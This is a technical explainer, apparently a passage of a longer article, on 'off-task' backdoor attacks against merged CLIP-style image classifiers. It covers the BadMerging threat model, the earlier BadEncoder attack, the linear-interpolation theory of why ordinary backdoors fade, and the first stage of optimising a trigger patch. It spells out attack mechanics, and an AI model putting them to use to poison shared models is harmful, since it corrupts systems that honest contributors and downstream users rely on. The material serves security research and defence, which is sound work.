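# Off-task backdoors in merged models: redirecting inputs to classes that other contributors trained

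## What is an off-task backdoor in a merged model?

Model merging combines the weights of several neural networks, each fine-tuned for a different task from the same pre-trained model, into one network, with little or no further training. The merged model can do all of the tasks, though usually less well than the specialists, and takes up the space of one model. An off-task backdoor is a hidden fault that one contributor plants in the merged model. The model classifies ordinary images normally, but it assigns images carrying a particular small patch to a class the attacker has chosen. That class belongs to a task that someone else contributed and that the attacker never trained on. Zhang, Chi and colleagues described the attack for image classifiers in *BadMerging* (2024). According to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a paper on defences, they were the first to investigate backdoor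 attacks in model merging.

### How a CLIP-style model classifies images

Zhang and colleagues work with CLIP and its close relatives, as most research on merging image classifiers does. CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two networks. A visual encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, the image feature. A text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. To classify an image $x$, the user writes down the names $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of the possible classes, often inside a phrase such as "a photo of a stop sign", and the model computes one score for each name:

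$$\text{score}(x, c_i) = \langle V(x), T(c_i) \rangle$$

$V$ is the visual encoder, $T$ is the text encoder, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score is high when the image feature and the text vector point in similar directions, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. For example, if a photograph of a 120 km/h sign has invented scores of 0.31 for "120 km/h limit", 0.28 for "80 km/h limit" and 0.20 for "stop sign", the model predicts "120 km/h limit".

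An ordinary classifier has a fixed set of outputs built into its last layer. In a CLIP-style model, the text encoder in effect generates the last layer from the class names the user supplies, so the same model can sort traffic signs by type or cars by model, depending on those names. In this setting, a task is a list of class names together with the images that someone wants to sort into them.

The pre-trained model is often mediocre at a specialised task, so people fine-tune it. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) measured an average accuracy of 48.3% for one of the smaller CLIP models on eight classification tasks, including traffic signs, satellite images and house numbers. Fine-tuning a separate copy on each task raised the average to 90.2%, but the copies' average accuracy on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs used as a control,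 fell from 63.4% to 48.2%.

Fine-tuning in this line of work changes only the visual encoder. Zhang and colleagues give the usual reasons for freezing the text encoder: training it brings no benefit, takes more computation, and damages the model's ability to handle arbitrary lists of classes. Freezing is also important for the attack, because the words "stop sign" then produce exactly the same text vector in every contributor's model and in the merged model, so only the image feature can change an answer.

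### Task vectors and the common ways of merging

Ilharco and colleagues gave the arithmetic of merging its present form. Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the weights of the pre-trained model and $\theta_i$ for the weights after contributor $i$ has fine-tuned them. The task vector is the difference,

$$\Delta\theta_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

that is, the record of how far and in which direction fine-tuning moved every single weight. A merge adds the task vectors back to the pre-trained weights, each multiplied by a number called the merging coefficient, $\lambda_i$:

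$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \, \Delta\theta_i$$

With one contributor and a coefficient of 1, the formula returns that contributor's model. With several contributors, the coefficients are usually well below 1, so the merge scales down every contribution, including a malicious one. For example, if one contributor's fine-tuning changed a weight by 0.010 and nobody else's changed it, a merge with a coefficient of 0.3 changes it by 0.003.

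Merging methods differ mainly in how they choose the coefficients and how they modify the task vectors before combining them. Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on five methods for combining different tasks. Task arithmetic, the simplest, adds up all the task vectors with one shared coefficient. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient using held-out data, while Zhang and colleagues fixed it at 0.3.

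*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam et al., 2023) tries to remove interference between contributors before combining their changes. It sets the small changes in each task vector to zero (the standard recipe keeps the largest 20%). Then, for each weight, it finds whether the upward or downward changes have the larger total, and combines only the changes in that direction.

*Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduces RegMean, which solves for merged weights layer by layer so that each layer's outputs are as close as possible to those of the individual models. RegMean needs a matrix of statistics about each layer's inputs, which contributors can compute on their private data and publish with their weights.

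AdaMerging (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns a separate coefficient for every task vector, or for every layer of every task vector. It adjusts the coefficients to make the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test images as confident as possible. *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposed Surgery, which can be added to any of the other methods. Surgery places a small module for each task after the merged visual encoder. The module estimates the gap between the merged model's image features and those of the model fine-tuned on that task, then subtracts it. The Surgery results that Zhang and colleagues report are for Surgery on top of AdaMerging.

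Merging lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the coefficients. In the experiments of *AdaMerging*, on eight tasks, task arithmetic and TIES both did best with a coefficient of 0.3, averaging 69.1% and 72.9% accuracy. AdaMerging averaged 80.1%, and a model trained on the data of all eight tasks together averaged 88.9%. Larger coefficients would preserve more of each contribution, but the contributions would then interfere with one another. People who merge models therefore have good reasons besides security to keep the coefficients small.

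### Backdoors, triggers and the three measurements

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model and that only a particular signal in the input sets off. The signal is the trigger. In the attacks discussed here it is a small patch that covers part of the image. Formally, a trigger consists of a mask $m$, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern $\delta$ that fills the patch. An image $x$ with the trigger is

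$$x \oplus t = \delta \odot m + (1 - m) \odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. In words: take the patch where the mask is 1 and leave the original image everywhere else. For their off-task experiments Zhang and colleagues used patches covering 1.5% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, about the area of a square 27 pixels wide. The target class is the class to which the attacker wants all such images to go.

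Researchers judge a backdoor in a merged model by three measures. Clean accuracy is the merged model's accuracy on ordinary images when every contributor is honest. Backdoored accuracy is its accuracy on the same images when one contributed model is malicious. Zhang and colleagues average both over all the merged tasks. The attack success rate is the share of test images from the target task that the backdoored model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. A successful attack needs a high attack success rate and a backdoored accuracy close to the clean accuracy, because a drop in accuracy would invite inspection.

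An attack success rate means little without a baseline, because a clean model may already put many images into the target class, with or without a patch. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), a paper on an earlier attack, reported such baselines. On a set of traffic signs, a clean classifier assigned 2.79% of the images with the patch to the target class. On a set of house numbers, the figure was 37.53%, because the target digit was the most common one in the data. For the traffic signs, a success rate of 40% would therefore be strong evidence of a backdoor, but for the house numbers it would be very weak evidence.

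The same three numbers distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary loss of accuracy. Merged models make many mistakes even without an attacker. The eight-task merges above are roughly ten to twenty points less accurate than the fine-tuned specialists. Yadav and colleagues trace this to interference, in which merging shrinks one contributor's important change to a weight because another contributor's change to that weight is irrelevant or opposite. These errors appear on ordinary images without a patch. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images about the same and, only when the patch is present, sends the affected images to one class that the attacker chose in advance. Measuring a merge's accuracy on normal test images will therefore reveal the interference but miss the backdoor.

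### On-task and off-task attacks

A merged model serves several tasks, and only one of them comes from the attacker. Zhang and colleagues use "adversary task" for the task that the attacker's model is trained on and advertised for, and "target task" for the task whose images the attacker wants misclassified. The attack is on-task if the two are the same, and off-task if the target task came from another contributor.

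In the paper's running example, the attacker contributes a model for CIFAR100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 everyday categories. In the on-task version, the target class is "aquarium fish", one of CIFAR100's own classes, and the merged model labels any CIFAR100 picture with the patch as an aquarium fish. In the off-task version, another contributor supplies a model for GTSRB, a benchmark of German traffic signs in 43 categories, and the attacker chooses the GTSRB class "stop sign" as the target. The merged model then classifies a 120 km/h sign with the patch as a stop sign, although the attacker trained on CIFAR100 pictures and the GTSRB contributor did nothing wrong. In a third example, the target class is "Acura RL", a car model in Cars196, a task of classifying 196 kinds of car.

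Put as a condition, an off-task attack succeeds on an image $x$ of the target task if

$$\arg\max_{c_i \in C_{\text{tgt}}} \langle V_{\text{merged}}(x \oplus t), T(c_i) \rangle = c, \qquad c \in C_{\text{tgt}}, \; c \notin C_{\text{adv}},$$

where $C_{\text{tgt}}$ is the list of class names in the target task, $C_{\text{adv}}$ the list in the adversary task and $c$ the target class. The left side is just the CLIP rule for picking an answer, applied to the merged visual encoder and an image with the trigger. Such an attack is possible at all because every contributor's task vector ends up in one visual encoder that all the tasks share, a mechanism that the next section takes apart.

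The condition refers to the target task only through its images and its list of class names, so an attacker who has chosen "stop sign" need not have GTSRB in mind. Zhang and colleagues state the aim as redirecting images in any task whose list contains the target class, whoever contributed the task and whatever its other classes are. If no list ever includes "stop sign", the model can never give that answer, so the backdoor cannot redirect images to it.

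*LoBAM* (2024), a later attack paper, keeps the same two categories and the same pair of datasets. It calls an attack on-task if the misclassification occurs on the dataset the attacker has access to, and off-task if it occurs on a separate one. The distinction only arises when a merge combines models for different tasks. Developers also merge models for the same task to get a more accurate one, and every attack on such a merge is on-task. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) concentrates on these single-task merges, on the grounds that a resilient backdoor is harder to create there, so its results are only indirectly relevant to off-task attacks.

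### What the attacker knows and controls

Zhang and colleagues have two situations in mind. In one, the attacker uploads a model to an open platform, shows that it performs very well on its advertised task, and waits for someone to download it for a merge. In the other, several companies agree to build a merged model together, each trains on its own private data, and one of them is dishonest. The attacker's means are the same in both:

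| | What the off-task attacker has |
|---|---|
| Contributed models | Exactly one; all the others are honest |
| Pre-trained model | The full weights |
| Adversary task | Its training data |
| Target class | The name and a few images of it (five by default) |
| Rest of the target task | Nothing: no other class names, no other images |
| Other contributors' tasks | No knowledge |
| Merging method and coefficients | No knowledge and no influence |

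The attacker has two goals, effectiveness and utility. Effectiveness is the redirection described above. Utility requires the contributed model to do its advertised task about as well as an honest model would, or nobody will choose it. It also requires the merged model to be about as accurate on every task as it would have been with an honest contribution.

This problem differs from older backdoor attacks because the attacker knows less. In those attacks, the victim deploys the same model that the attacker prepared. Here the victim deploys a merged model, and the attacker doesn't know which other models it will include or how much weight its own will get. An off-task attacker also doesn't know which classes the merged model will choose among. Randomly chosen class names and altered versions of the attacker's few images make up for some of this missing knowledge, as a later section explains.

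Backdoor attacks on merged models resemble those on federated learning, but the attacker has much less information. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model over many rounds without pooling their data, and a dishonest participant can try to corrupt it. Jin and colleagues describe merging as an extreme case of federated learning with a single round of exchange. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers in the federated setting can access the other participants' task space and gradients (the adjustments computed during training), which makes it easy to get the backdoor into the shared model. A contributor to a merge has only one round, so they hand over one file and get no feedback.

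### BadEncoder, the forerunner

The idea of attacking a task that one does not own is older than research on merging. Jia, Liu and Gong's *BadEncoder* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2022) attacks an image encoder before anybody has built a classifier on it. Customers might download a pre-trained encoder from a company or a stranger on the internet, use it to turn their images into features, and train small classifiers on those features. A tampered encoder can carry a backdoor into those classifiers even though the attacker has no access to the customers' data or training.

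The attacker in *BadEncoder* chooses a target task and a target class ("stop sign" in one example), collects one or more images of that class from the internet as reference inputs, and assembles a set of unlabelled images. The attacker then modifies the encoder so that unlabelled images with the trigger get nearly the same features as the reference inputs. The reference inputs and ordinary images keep nearly the features that the clean encoder gave them, and preserving the features of ordinary images keeps customers from noticing a drop in quality. A classifier that recognises the reference input as a stop sign will then classify any input with the trigger as a stop sign too, because their features are almost identical.

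In the 2021 experiments, the attack sent between 95.04% and 99.73% of images with the trigger to the target class across six combinations of pre-training data and target task. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than one percentage point in most cases. The attack also succeeded against the CLIP image encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Its success depended heavily on the reference input. The success rate was 99.73% with one picture of a truck as the reference, 11.64% with another and 0.23% with a third. Jia and colleagues note that the attack needs at least one reference input that the customer's classifier labels correctly.

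The off-task attack on merging shares several features with *BadEncoder*: a target class from someone else's task, a handful of images of that class, and a manipulation of the visual encoder that no downstream party can detect from accuracy figures. But the attacker supplies less of the final system. In *BadEncoder*, the customer uses the attacker's whole encoder. In a merge, the attacker supplies one term of a sum, multiplied by about 0.3, and the other terms include a task vector that an honest contributor trained to tell the target task's classes apart. Zhang and colleagues had to optimise the trigger patch itself, whereas *BadEncoder* could use a plain white square.

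### Which assumptions are realistic

Much of the threat model matches how people merge models. In the formulation of Jin and colleagues, which predates any work on attacks, one group fine-tunes and releases models and another merges them. The training data stays private, so the second group can't examine what went into a model. People also merge strangers' models in practice, at least in research. Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models, for text models compatible with their own, found 427 candidates, and tried adding each one's task vector. They kept whichever gave the best result on held-out data, and the average accuracy on four language tasks rose from 78.1% to 78.6%. Selecting models this way favors useful ones, including backdoored models that meet their utility goal.

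Any contributor would have full access to the pre-trained weights, since fine-tuning requires them and merging requires everyone to start from the same ones. Freezing the text encoder is common practice. Later researchers have found the other assumptions plausible enough to adopt. *Backdoor Vectors* uses the threat model of Zhang and colleagues. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024), a paper on defence, the attacker also knows neither the other models nor the merging method, and the defender has a set of model files but doesn't know which of them contains a backdoor.

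Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the full list of class names in the target task, even in the collaborative scenario. This restricts the attacker more than reality would, because companies that agree to merge their models would normally tell each other which tasks they are contributing, and an attacker among them would then have the list.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. One is that the malicious model always gets into the merge, which is far from certain on an open platform with hundreds of candidates, however good the model is. The attacker also has to guess a class that will appear in someone else's task. In most of the experiments in *BadMerging*, the target class comes from a task that is already part of the merge, so the published success rates apply only when the guess is correct. "Stop sign" is a reasonable guess for an attacker who expects a traffic-sign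 task, but a guess at one of 196 car models would fail far more often. The wording may matter too, because the text vector depends on the exact phrase, and the person running the merged model chooses that phrase.

The few images of the target class must come from the same domain as the target task. Photographs of an Acura RL are easy to find. But one of the target classes that Zhang and colleagues tested is "forest" in EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, so ordinary photographs of a forest would not work.

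Finally, the attacker must be able to put the patch on the images that the merged model receives. In the experiments, the patch is added digitally at a fixed position, with the exact pixel values that the attacker computed. This setup fits a system to which people upload files, such as the authentication check that Zhang and colleagues mention as a possible victim. It fits the road sign much less well, because a sticker on a real sign appears to the camera at varying sizes, angles and brightness. The stop-sign example shows clearly what the attack does to a classifier, but the success rates measured with digital patches are weak evidence of how well it would work against a car.

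## Why can weights trained on one task redirect images in another?

All the tasks in a merged model share one visual encoder, so a contributor who trains on CIFAR100 also changes how the model processes photographs of cars and traffic signs. Honest contributors cause these changes by accident, while an off-task attacker deliberately tries to move the image feature of any car photograph with the trigger to one particular place in feature space.

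### One text vector for each class name

The attacker can find that place in advance because, with the text encoder frozen, "Acura RL" has the same text vector in every model. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who merge models want identical text vectors because they keep the contributors' feature spaces from conflicting. If contributors fine-tuned their text encoders too, the merged model's vector for "Acura RL" would depend on everybody's training, and the attacker could only guess it.

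If the backdoor pushes images toward a class's text vector, it should work in any task that lists the class, whatever the other classes are. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four artificial tasks, each containing "Acura RL" and enough classes drawn at random from other datasets, such as pet breeds, to match the 196 classes of Cars196. They fine-tuned a benign model for each task and merged it with the same malicious model as before. The attack success rate was between 95.77% and 97.55%, compared with 96.28% on Cars196. The experiment covers only one target class, but it supports the idea that the attack works through the text vector and not through some peculiarity of the car dataset.

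### The region of features that belongs to a class

For a given list of class names, the model assigns an image to the target class $c$ if the image feature $F$ gives $c$ a higher score than every other class $c_i$. The inequality $\langle F, T(c)\rangle > \langle F, T(c_i)\rangle$ is the same as $\langle F, T(c) - T(c_i)\rangle > 0$, so the features that produce the answer $c$ form the region

$$R_c = \{F : \langle F,\, T(c) - T(c_i)\rangle > 0 \ \text{ for every } c_i \neq c\}.$$

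Each inequality holds on a half-space, one side of a flat boundary through the origin of feature space. Cars196 has 196 classes, so the region for "Acura RL" is the intersection of 195 half-spaces. The inner product $\langle F, T(c) - T(c_i)\rangle$ is the lead of the target class over $c_i$, and $F$ lies in the region if all 195 leads are positive.

An intersection of half-spaces is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the region stays inside it. To see this, take two features $F_0$ and $F_1$ in $R_c$ and mix them in proportions $1-p$ and $p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. The lead of the mixture over any other class is

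$$\langle (1-p)F_0 + pF_1,\; T(c) - T(c_i)\rangle = (1-p)\,\langle F_0, T(c)-T(c_i)\rangle + p\,\langle F_1, T(c)-T(c_i)\rangle.$$

Both terms on the right are at least zero, and at least one is positive, so the mixture is also in $R_c$. The argument needs only that the text vectors stay fixed and that the score is an inner product. *From Parameters to Feature Space* uses the same property when it treats the frozen text encoder as a linear prediction head. The argument also holds if an implementation first rescales every image feature to the same length, as CLIP does, because dividing a feature by a positive number changes the size of its leads but not their signs.

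The shape of the region may also explain why it is harder to redirect images to some target classes. Zhang and colleagues found slightly lower success rates on Cars196 and GTSRB and attributed them to similar classes, such as "120 km/h limit" and "80 km/h limit", whose text vectors lie close together. The flat boundary between two nearly identical vectors passes close to both, so a feature that has moved most of the way to "80 km/h limit" may still be on the "120 km/h limit" side.

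### Why ordinary backdoors fade in a merge

A fixed target is not enough. Zhang and colleagues first tried existing attacks, including BadNets, a 2017 method that trains a model to associate a fixed patch with the target class. They also tried Dynamic Backdoor, which optimises the patch during training. They merged six models, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task and "Acura RL" from Cars196 as the off-task target class. The table gives the 2024 attack success rates in per cent.

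| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, on-task | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| BadNets, on-task | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| Dynamic Backdoor, on-task | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 | 15.98 |
| BadNets, off-task | – | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Dynamic Backdoor, off-task | – | 1.95 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.31 |

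The off-task rows have no figure for the model before merging because nobody would use the attacker's CIFAR100 model on its own to classify cars. Random guessing among the 196 car classes would pick "Acura RL" about 0.5% of the time, so BadNets has almost no effect off-task.

To explain the collapse, Zhang and colleagues separate the merged weights into three parts:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{benign}} + \lambda\,\Delta\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

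$\Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}$ is the sum of the honest task vectors, each multiplied by its merging coefficient. $\Delta\theta_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's task vector, and $\lambda$ is its merging coefficient. BadNets trains the attacker's model as a whole, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. At that setting, the merged model should respond to the trigger patch much as the attacker's model does, since no honest contributor trained on the patch. At $\lambda = 0$, the attacker's changes are absent, and the model classifies an image with the patch by the rest of its content. Task arithmetic used $\lambda = 0.3$, a setting BadNets did not train the model for.

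Results from merging several models for the same task support the same explanation. The simplest way to merge them is plain averaging, which gives each of $N$ models a coefficient of $1/N$. Zhang and colleagues found that the success rates of the older attacks quickly fell to zero as $N$ increased.

### How image features move as the coefficient changes

The outcome for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 depends on how the image feature moves as $\lambda$ changes. Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of images with the trigger at different values of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the features formed a compact cluster, which the model classified as the target class. As $\lambda$ fell, each feature moved away from the cluster in a roughly straight line towards the position that matched the image's content. The pattern appeared for BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor, with both CIFAR100 and ImageNet100 as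 the adversary task. This evidence is only suggestive, because the features have hundreds of dimensions and a curved path can look straight in a two-dimensional plot.

Better evidence comes from research on merging that has nothing to do with attacks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, studied models fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pre-trained model. They found that averaging the weights of two such models has nearly the same effect as averaging their features. If $f^{(\ell)}(\theta)$ is the output of layer $\ell$ in a network with weights $\theta$, then for every layer and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

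$$f^{(\ell)}(\alpha\theta_i + (1-\alpha)\theta_j) \approx \alpha f^{(\ell)}(\theta_i) + (1-\alpha) f^{(\ell)}(\theta_j).$$

When two models are fine-tuned on different tasks from the same pretrained model, mixing their weights often produces roughly the same features as mixing the two models' features directly. This is called cross-task linearity. In one set of experiments, researchers mixed the weights of such pairs with $\alpha$ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and tested the mixed models on images from both tasks. In the last three layers, the mixed model's features pointed in almost the same direction as the mixture of the two original models' features. The researchers compared lengths only at $\alpha = 0.5$, and those agreed too. The two original models' features differed noticeably from each other, so the match can't be explained by the models having nearly identical features to begin with.

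Zhou and colleagues then tested task arithmetic on fine-tuned vision transformers and text models that other researchers, including Ilharco and colleagues, had released. A model with two task vectors added produced features close to the average of those from two models, each with one of the vectors added at double strength. They also averaged two models' features partway through the network and fed the result into the remaining layers of the pre-trained model. This hybrid could do both tasks, whereas the features of a single fine-tuned model supported only one. Averaging features therefore preserves behaviour from both models, at least for ordinary classification.

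Zhou and colleagues found that the linearity was stronger with longer pre-training and when the pre-training data was more similar to the fine-tuning data. The similarity between the two fine-tuning tasks had little effect, so an attacker's adversary task need not resemble the target task for features to mix in this way. They caution that the linearity may not hold for arbitrary networks and that their evidence is mainly empirical, and they left large language models for later work.

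For a merge with a malicious contribution, the weights $\theta(\lambda)$ lie on the straight line between $\theta(0)$ and $\theta(1)$, so the feature of an image with the trigger should be approximately

$$F(\lambda) \approx (1-\lambda)\,F(0) + \lambda\,F(1).$$

Because the scores are linear in the feature, they mix in the same proportions. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the merge behaves roughly like a weighted vote, with 70% of the weight on the model without the attacker's changes and 30% on the fully backdoored model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "stop sign" trails "120 km/h limit" by 0.10 at $\lambda = 0$ and leads by 0.15 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.3$ the lead is $0.7 \times (-0.10) + 0.3 \times 0.15 = -0.025$, so the model still gives the right answer, although the backdoor works at full strength. The answer changes only once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. More generally, the backdoor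 works at a coefficient of 0.3 only if the lead at full strength is more than $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times the deficit at $\lambda = 0$.

Ordinary backdoor training doesn't need to produce such a large lead, since a narrow one already gives 100% success before merging. This account also fits Dynamic Backdoor's better on-task results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its optimised patch may already have some effect at $\lambda = 0$, which would reduce the deficit. The deficit is probably larger in the off-task case, because the honest contributor for Cars196 has trained the encoder to recognise the correct car.

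### How far the path can bend

The linearity is approximate, and the error has a known upper limit under certain assumptions. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the weights at the two ends of the line, and let $\Delta(\alpha)$ be the gap between the true feature at a point $\alpha$ along the line and the straight-line mixture. The 2026 bound in *From Parameters to Feature Space* is

$$\|\Delta(\alpha)\| \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\|\delta\|^2.$$

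Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is an upper limit on how sharply the network's output curves as the weights move along the line, not a merging coefficient, despite its symbol. The proof treats the output as a single number, so the bound applies to each entry of the image feature separately.

The second derivative of the output along the line is at most $\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2$ in size. At the point $\alpha$, the gap between a curve and the straight line joining its ends is, up to sign, the integral of the second derivative weighted by a triangle. The triangle rises from zero at one end to a height of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ at $\alpha$ and falls back to zero at the other end. Its base is 1, so its area is $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$, which is the factor in the bound.

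At $\alpha = 0.5$ the factor is 0.125, its maximum. At $\alpha = 0.3$ it is 0.105, or 84% of the maximum, so the usual coefficient gives the path almost as much room to bend as an even mixture would. (A remark in the 2026 paper puts the area at 0.25 for $\alpha = 0.5$, but 0.25 is the triangle's height, and the paper's own proof gives 0.125.)

Zhou and colleagues derived the same main term in 2024. They limited the curvature only at a single point, which left an extra error term that the later version avoids by assuming a limit along the whole line. They also reported a strong correlation between the measured gaps and this main term. The correlation supports the predicted growth of the gap with distance and curvature, but it does not show whether the gap is small enough to leave the classification unchanged.

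If the straight-line mixture differs from the true image feature by an error $e$, the target class $c$'s lead over class $c_i$ changes by at most $\|e\| \cdot \|T(c) - T(c_i)\|$. If every lead of the mixture is larger than this amount, the true feature also lies in the target region. Doubling the length of the attacker's task vector quadruples the largest possible error, if the curvature limit stays the same. Pushing the weights further to gain a bigger lead therefore also makes the straight-line prediction less dependable.

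This approximate linearity is compatible with an earlier result. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) showed that a linear approximation of a network, made at the pre-trained weights, performs worse than the real fine-tuned models. That approximation follows the tangent at one end of the line, while cross-task linearity joins two known ends. Under the same limit on curvature, the tangent can be off by $\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2/2$ at the far end, four times the largest possible gap between the curve and the line that joins its ends.

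The straight-line picture fits task arithmetic best because task arithmetic multiplies the attacker's whole task vector by one coefficient. RegMean and layer-wise AdaMerging scale each layer differently, so their merged weights may not lie on the line between $\theta(0)$ and $\theta(1)$, and the bound does not apply to them directly.

### Does the target region have a curved boundary?

If the features move along a nearly straight line and the region is convex, an attacker could try to keep the whole line inside the region by putting both ends there. Zhang and colleagues build their attack on this idea. They start with a trigger that already works on the pre-trained model (an inherent trigger) and reinforce it by fine-tuning. But they found that some images still ended up in other classes at intermediate coefficients. Their explanation is that the target class has a non-linear boundary. They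 illustrate this with a sketch in which a feature lies inside the region at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ but outside it at $\lambda = 0.3$.

The sketch is possible, but the explanation cannot be right for a model with fixed text vectors. The boundary bends only at the edges where its flat pieces meet, like the surface of a cut gemstone. It has no dents, so a straight line between two points inside the region cannot leave it. If a feature leaves the region, either the path from $F(0)$ to $F(1)$ was curved or one of its ends was outside the region. This is an inference from the scoring formula that Zhang and colleagues do not make.

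The paper's own data make the second cause plausible for off-task attacks. The attacker optimises the trigger on the pre-trained model, but the line actually starts, at $\lambda = 0$, from the merge of all the honest contributions. Under task arithmetic, an on-task trigger optimised this way sent 96.44% of images to the target class in the honest merge, but an off-task trigger sent only 61.08%. So for about 39% of the images in the off-task case, the line started outside the region, and a curved boundary isn't needed to explain a failure at $\lambda = 0.3$. The other end of the line is also uncertain, because the attacker's model only approximates the merge at $\lambda = 1$.

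For the on-task trigger, only 3.56% of images started outside, so curvature of the path might account for more of the failures there. The published experiments do not separate the two causes. One could separate them by computing the features of the same images at strengths 0, 0.3 and 1 in the same merge, and counting how many have both ends inside and the middle outside. The cause affects how to interpret the feature-interpolation loss, which trains on straight-line mixtures of features. If an end lies outside, the loss can compensate by requiring a larger lead at full strength. If the path curves, the mixtures differ slightly from the features that the merged model will produce, and the loss helps only to the extent that the extra lead covers the difference.

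### What near-orthogonal task vectors explain

The honest contributors' changes may also leave the attacker's largely intact, because the task vectors of different tasks are close to orthogonal. Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.042 between them, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

This is why honest contributions do not simply cancel a malicious one. Suppose five honest task vectors have the same length and coefficient as the attacker's, and each has a cosine of 0.042 with it. Together they add only $5 \times 0.042 = 0.21$ times the attacker's own contribution along the attacker's direction, and this reinforces the attacker's change. Apart from the scaling by $\lambda$, that change survives the merge almost intact. BadNets therefore fails mainly because of the small coefficient and the competing scores, and much less because other contributors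 erase its change to the weights.

But orthogonal changes to the weights need not have separate effects on the images. Take a tiny network with output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. A change to $w_1$ alone and a change to $w_2$ alone are exactly orthogonal, yet both alter the output for any input in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are non-zero. To know whether one contributor's changes affect another's images, one has to look at the function that the network computes. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* does this through a property called weight disentanglement, which relates changes in the weights to changes in the function. According to Zhou and colleagues, the exact property is too idealistic to hold in practice, and cross-task linearity gives a looser version of it. With $k$ task vectors $\tau_i$ and coefficients $\alpha_i$, the looser version is

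$$f\Big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\tau_i;\,x\Big) \approx \frac{1}{k+1} f(\theta_{\text{pre}};x) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k+1}\, f\big(\theta_{\text{pre}} + (k+1)\alpha_i\tau_i;\,x\big).$$

Each term in the second sum depends on one contributor's task vector, but every term takes the same image $x$. The formula allows the CIFAR100 term to vary even when $x$ is a photograph of a car, which leaves room for an off-task backdoor. The result also rests on a strong assumption of linearity. For six tasks and a coefficient of 0.3, the formula multiplies each task vector by $7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$, so the linearity would have to hold at more than twice the distance that fine-tuning covered. Zhou and colleagues' main checks of task arithmetic used task vectors scaled by 0.4.

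Zhang and colleagues also use near-orthogonality to hypothesise that honest task vectors have little effect on the adversary task, and that an attacker can therefore design the trigger on the pre-trained model without knowing the rest of the merge. The 96.44% on-task figure fits this hypothesis well. The hypothesis holds less well off-task, where the figure is 61.08%, because the honest merge then includes a task vector trained on the images that the attacker wants to redirect. That vector may be just as orthogonal to the attacker's as the others are, but it still changes the model's scores for those images.

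## How does the two-stage attack work when the attacker owns the target task?

In the on-task version of BadMerging, the attacker already has all the target task's class names, along with training images similar to those the merged model will receive.

The attacker doesn't know the merging coefficient $\lambda$, so Zhang and colleagues make the trigger work at both ends of its range. The features at values in between then also tend to stay in the target region. The first stage covers $\lambda = 0$, where only the patch itself can redirect an image, and the second covers $\lambda = 1$.

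### Stage 1: a trigger that works without the attacker's model

In the first stage the attacker looks for a patch $t$ that makes the merge of all the honest contributions answer with the target class $c$:

$$\min_t \sum_{x \in D_{\text{adv}}} \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big[M_{\theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}}(x \oplus t,\, C_{\text{adv}}),\; c\big]$$

$D_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's dataset, $C_{\text{adv}}$ the list of class names, and $M_\theta$ the whole model with visual-encoder weights $\theta$, which returns one score per class. $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ and a desired class $c$ it equals

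$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(s, c) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq c} e^{-\kappa (s_c - s_i)}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed constant that CLIP-style models multiply into their scores (100 in OpenAI's released models). The loss is near zero when $c$ leads every other class clearly and grows as $c$ falls behind.

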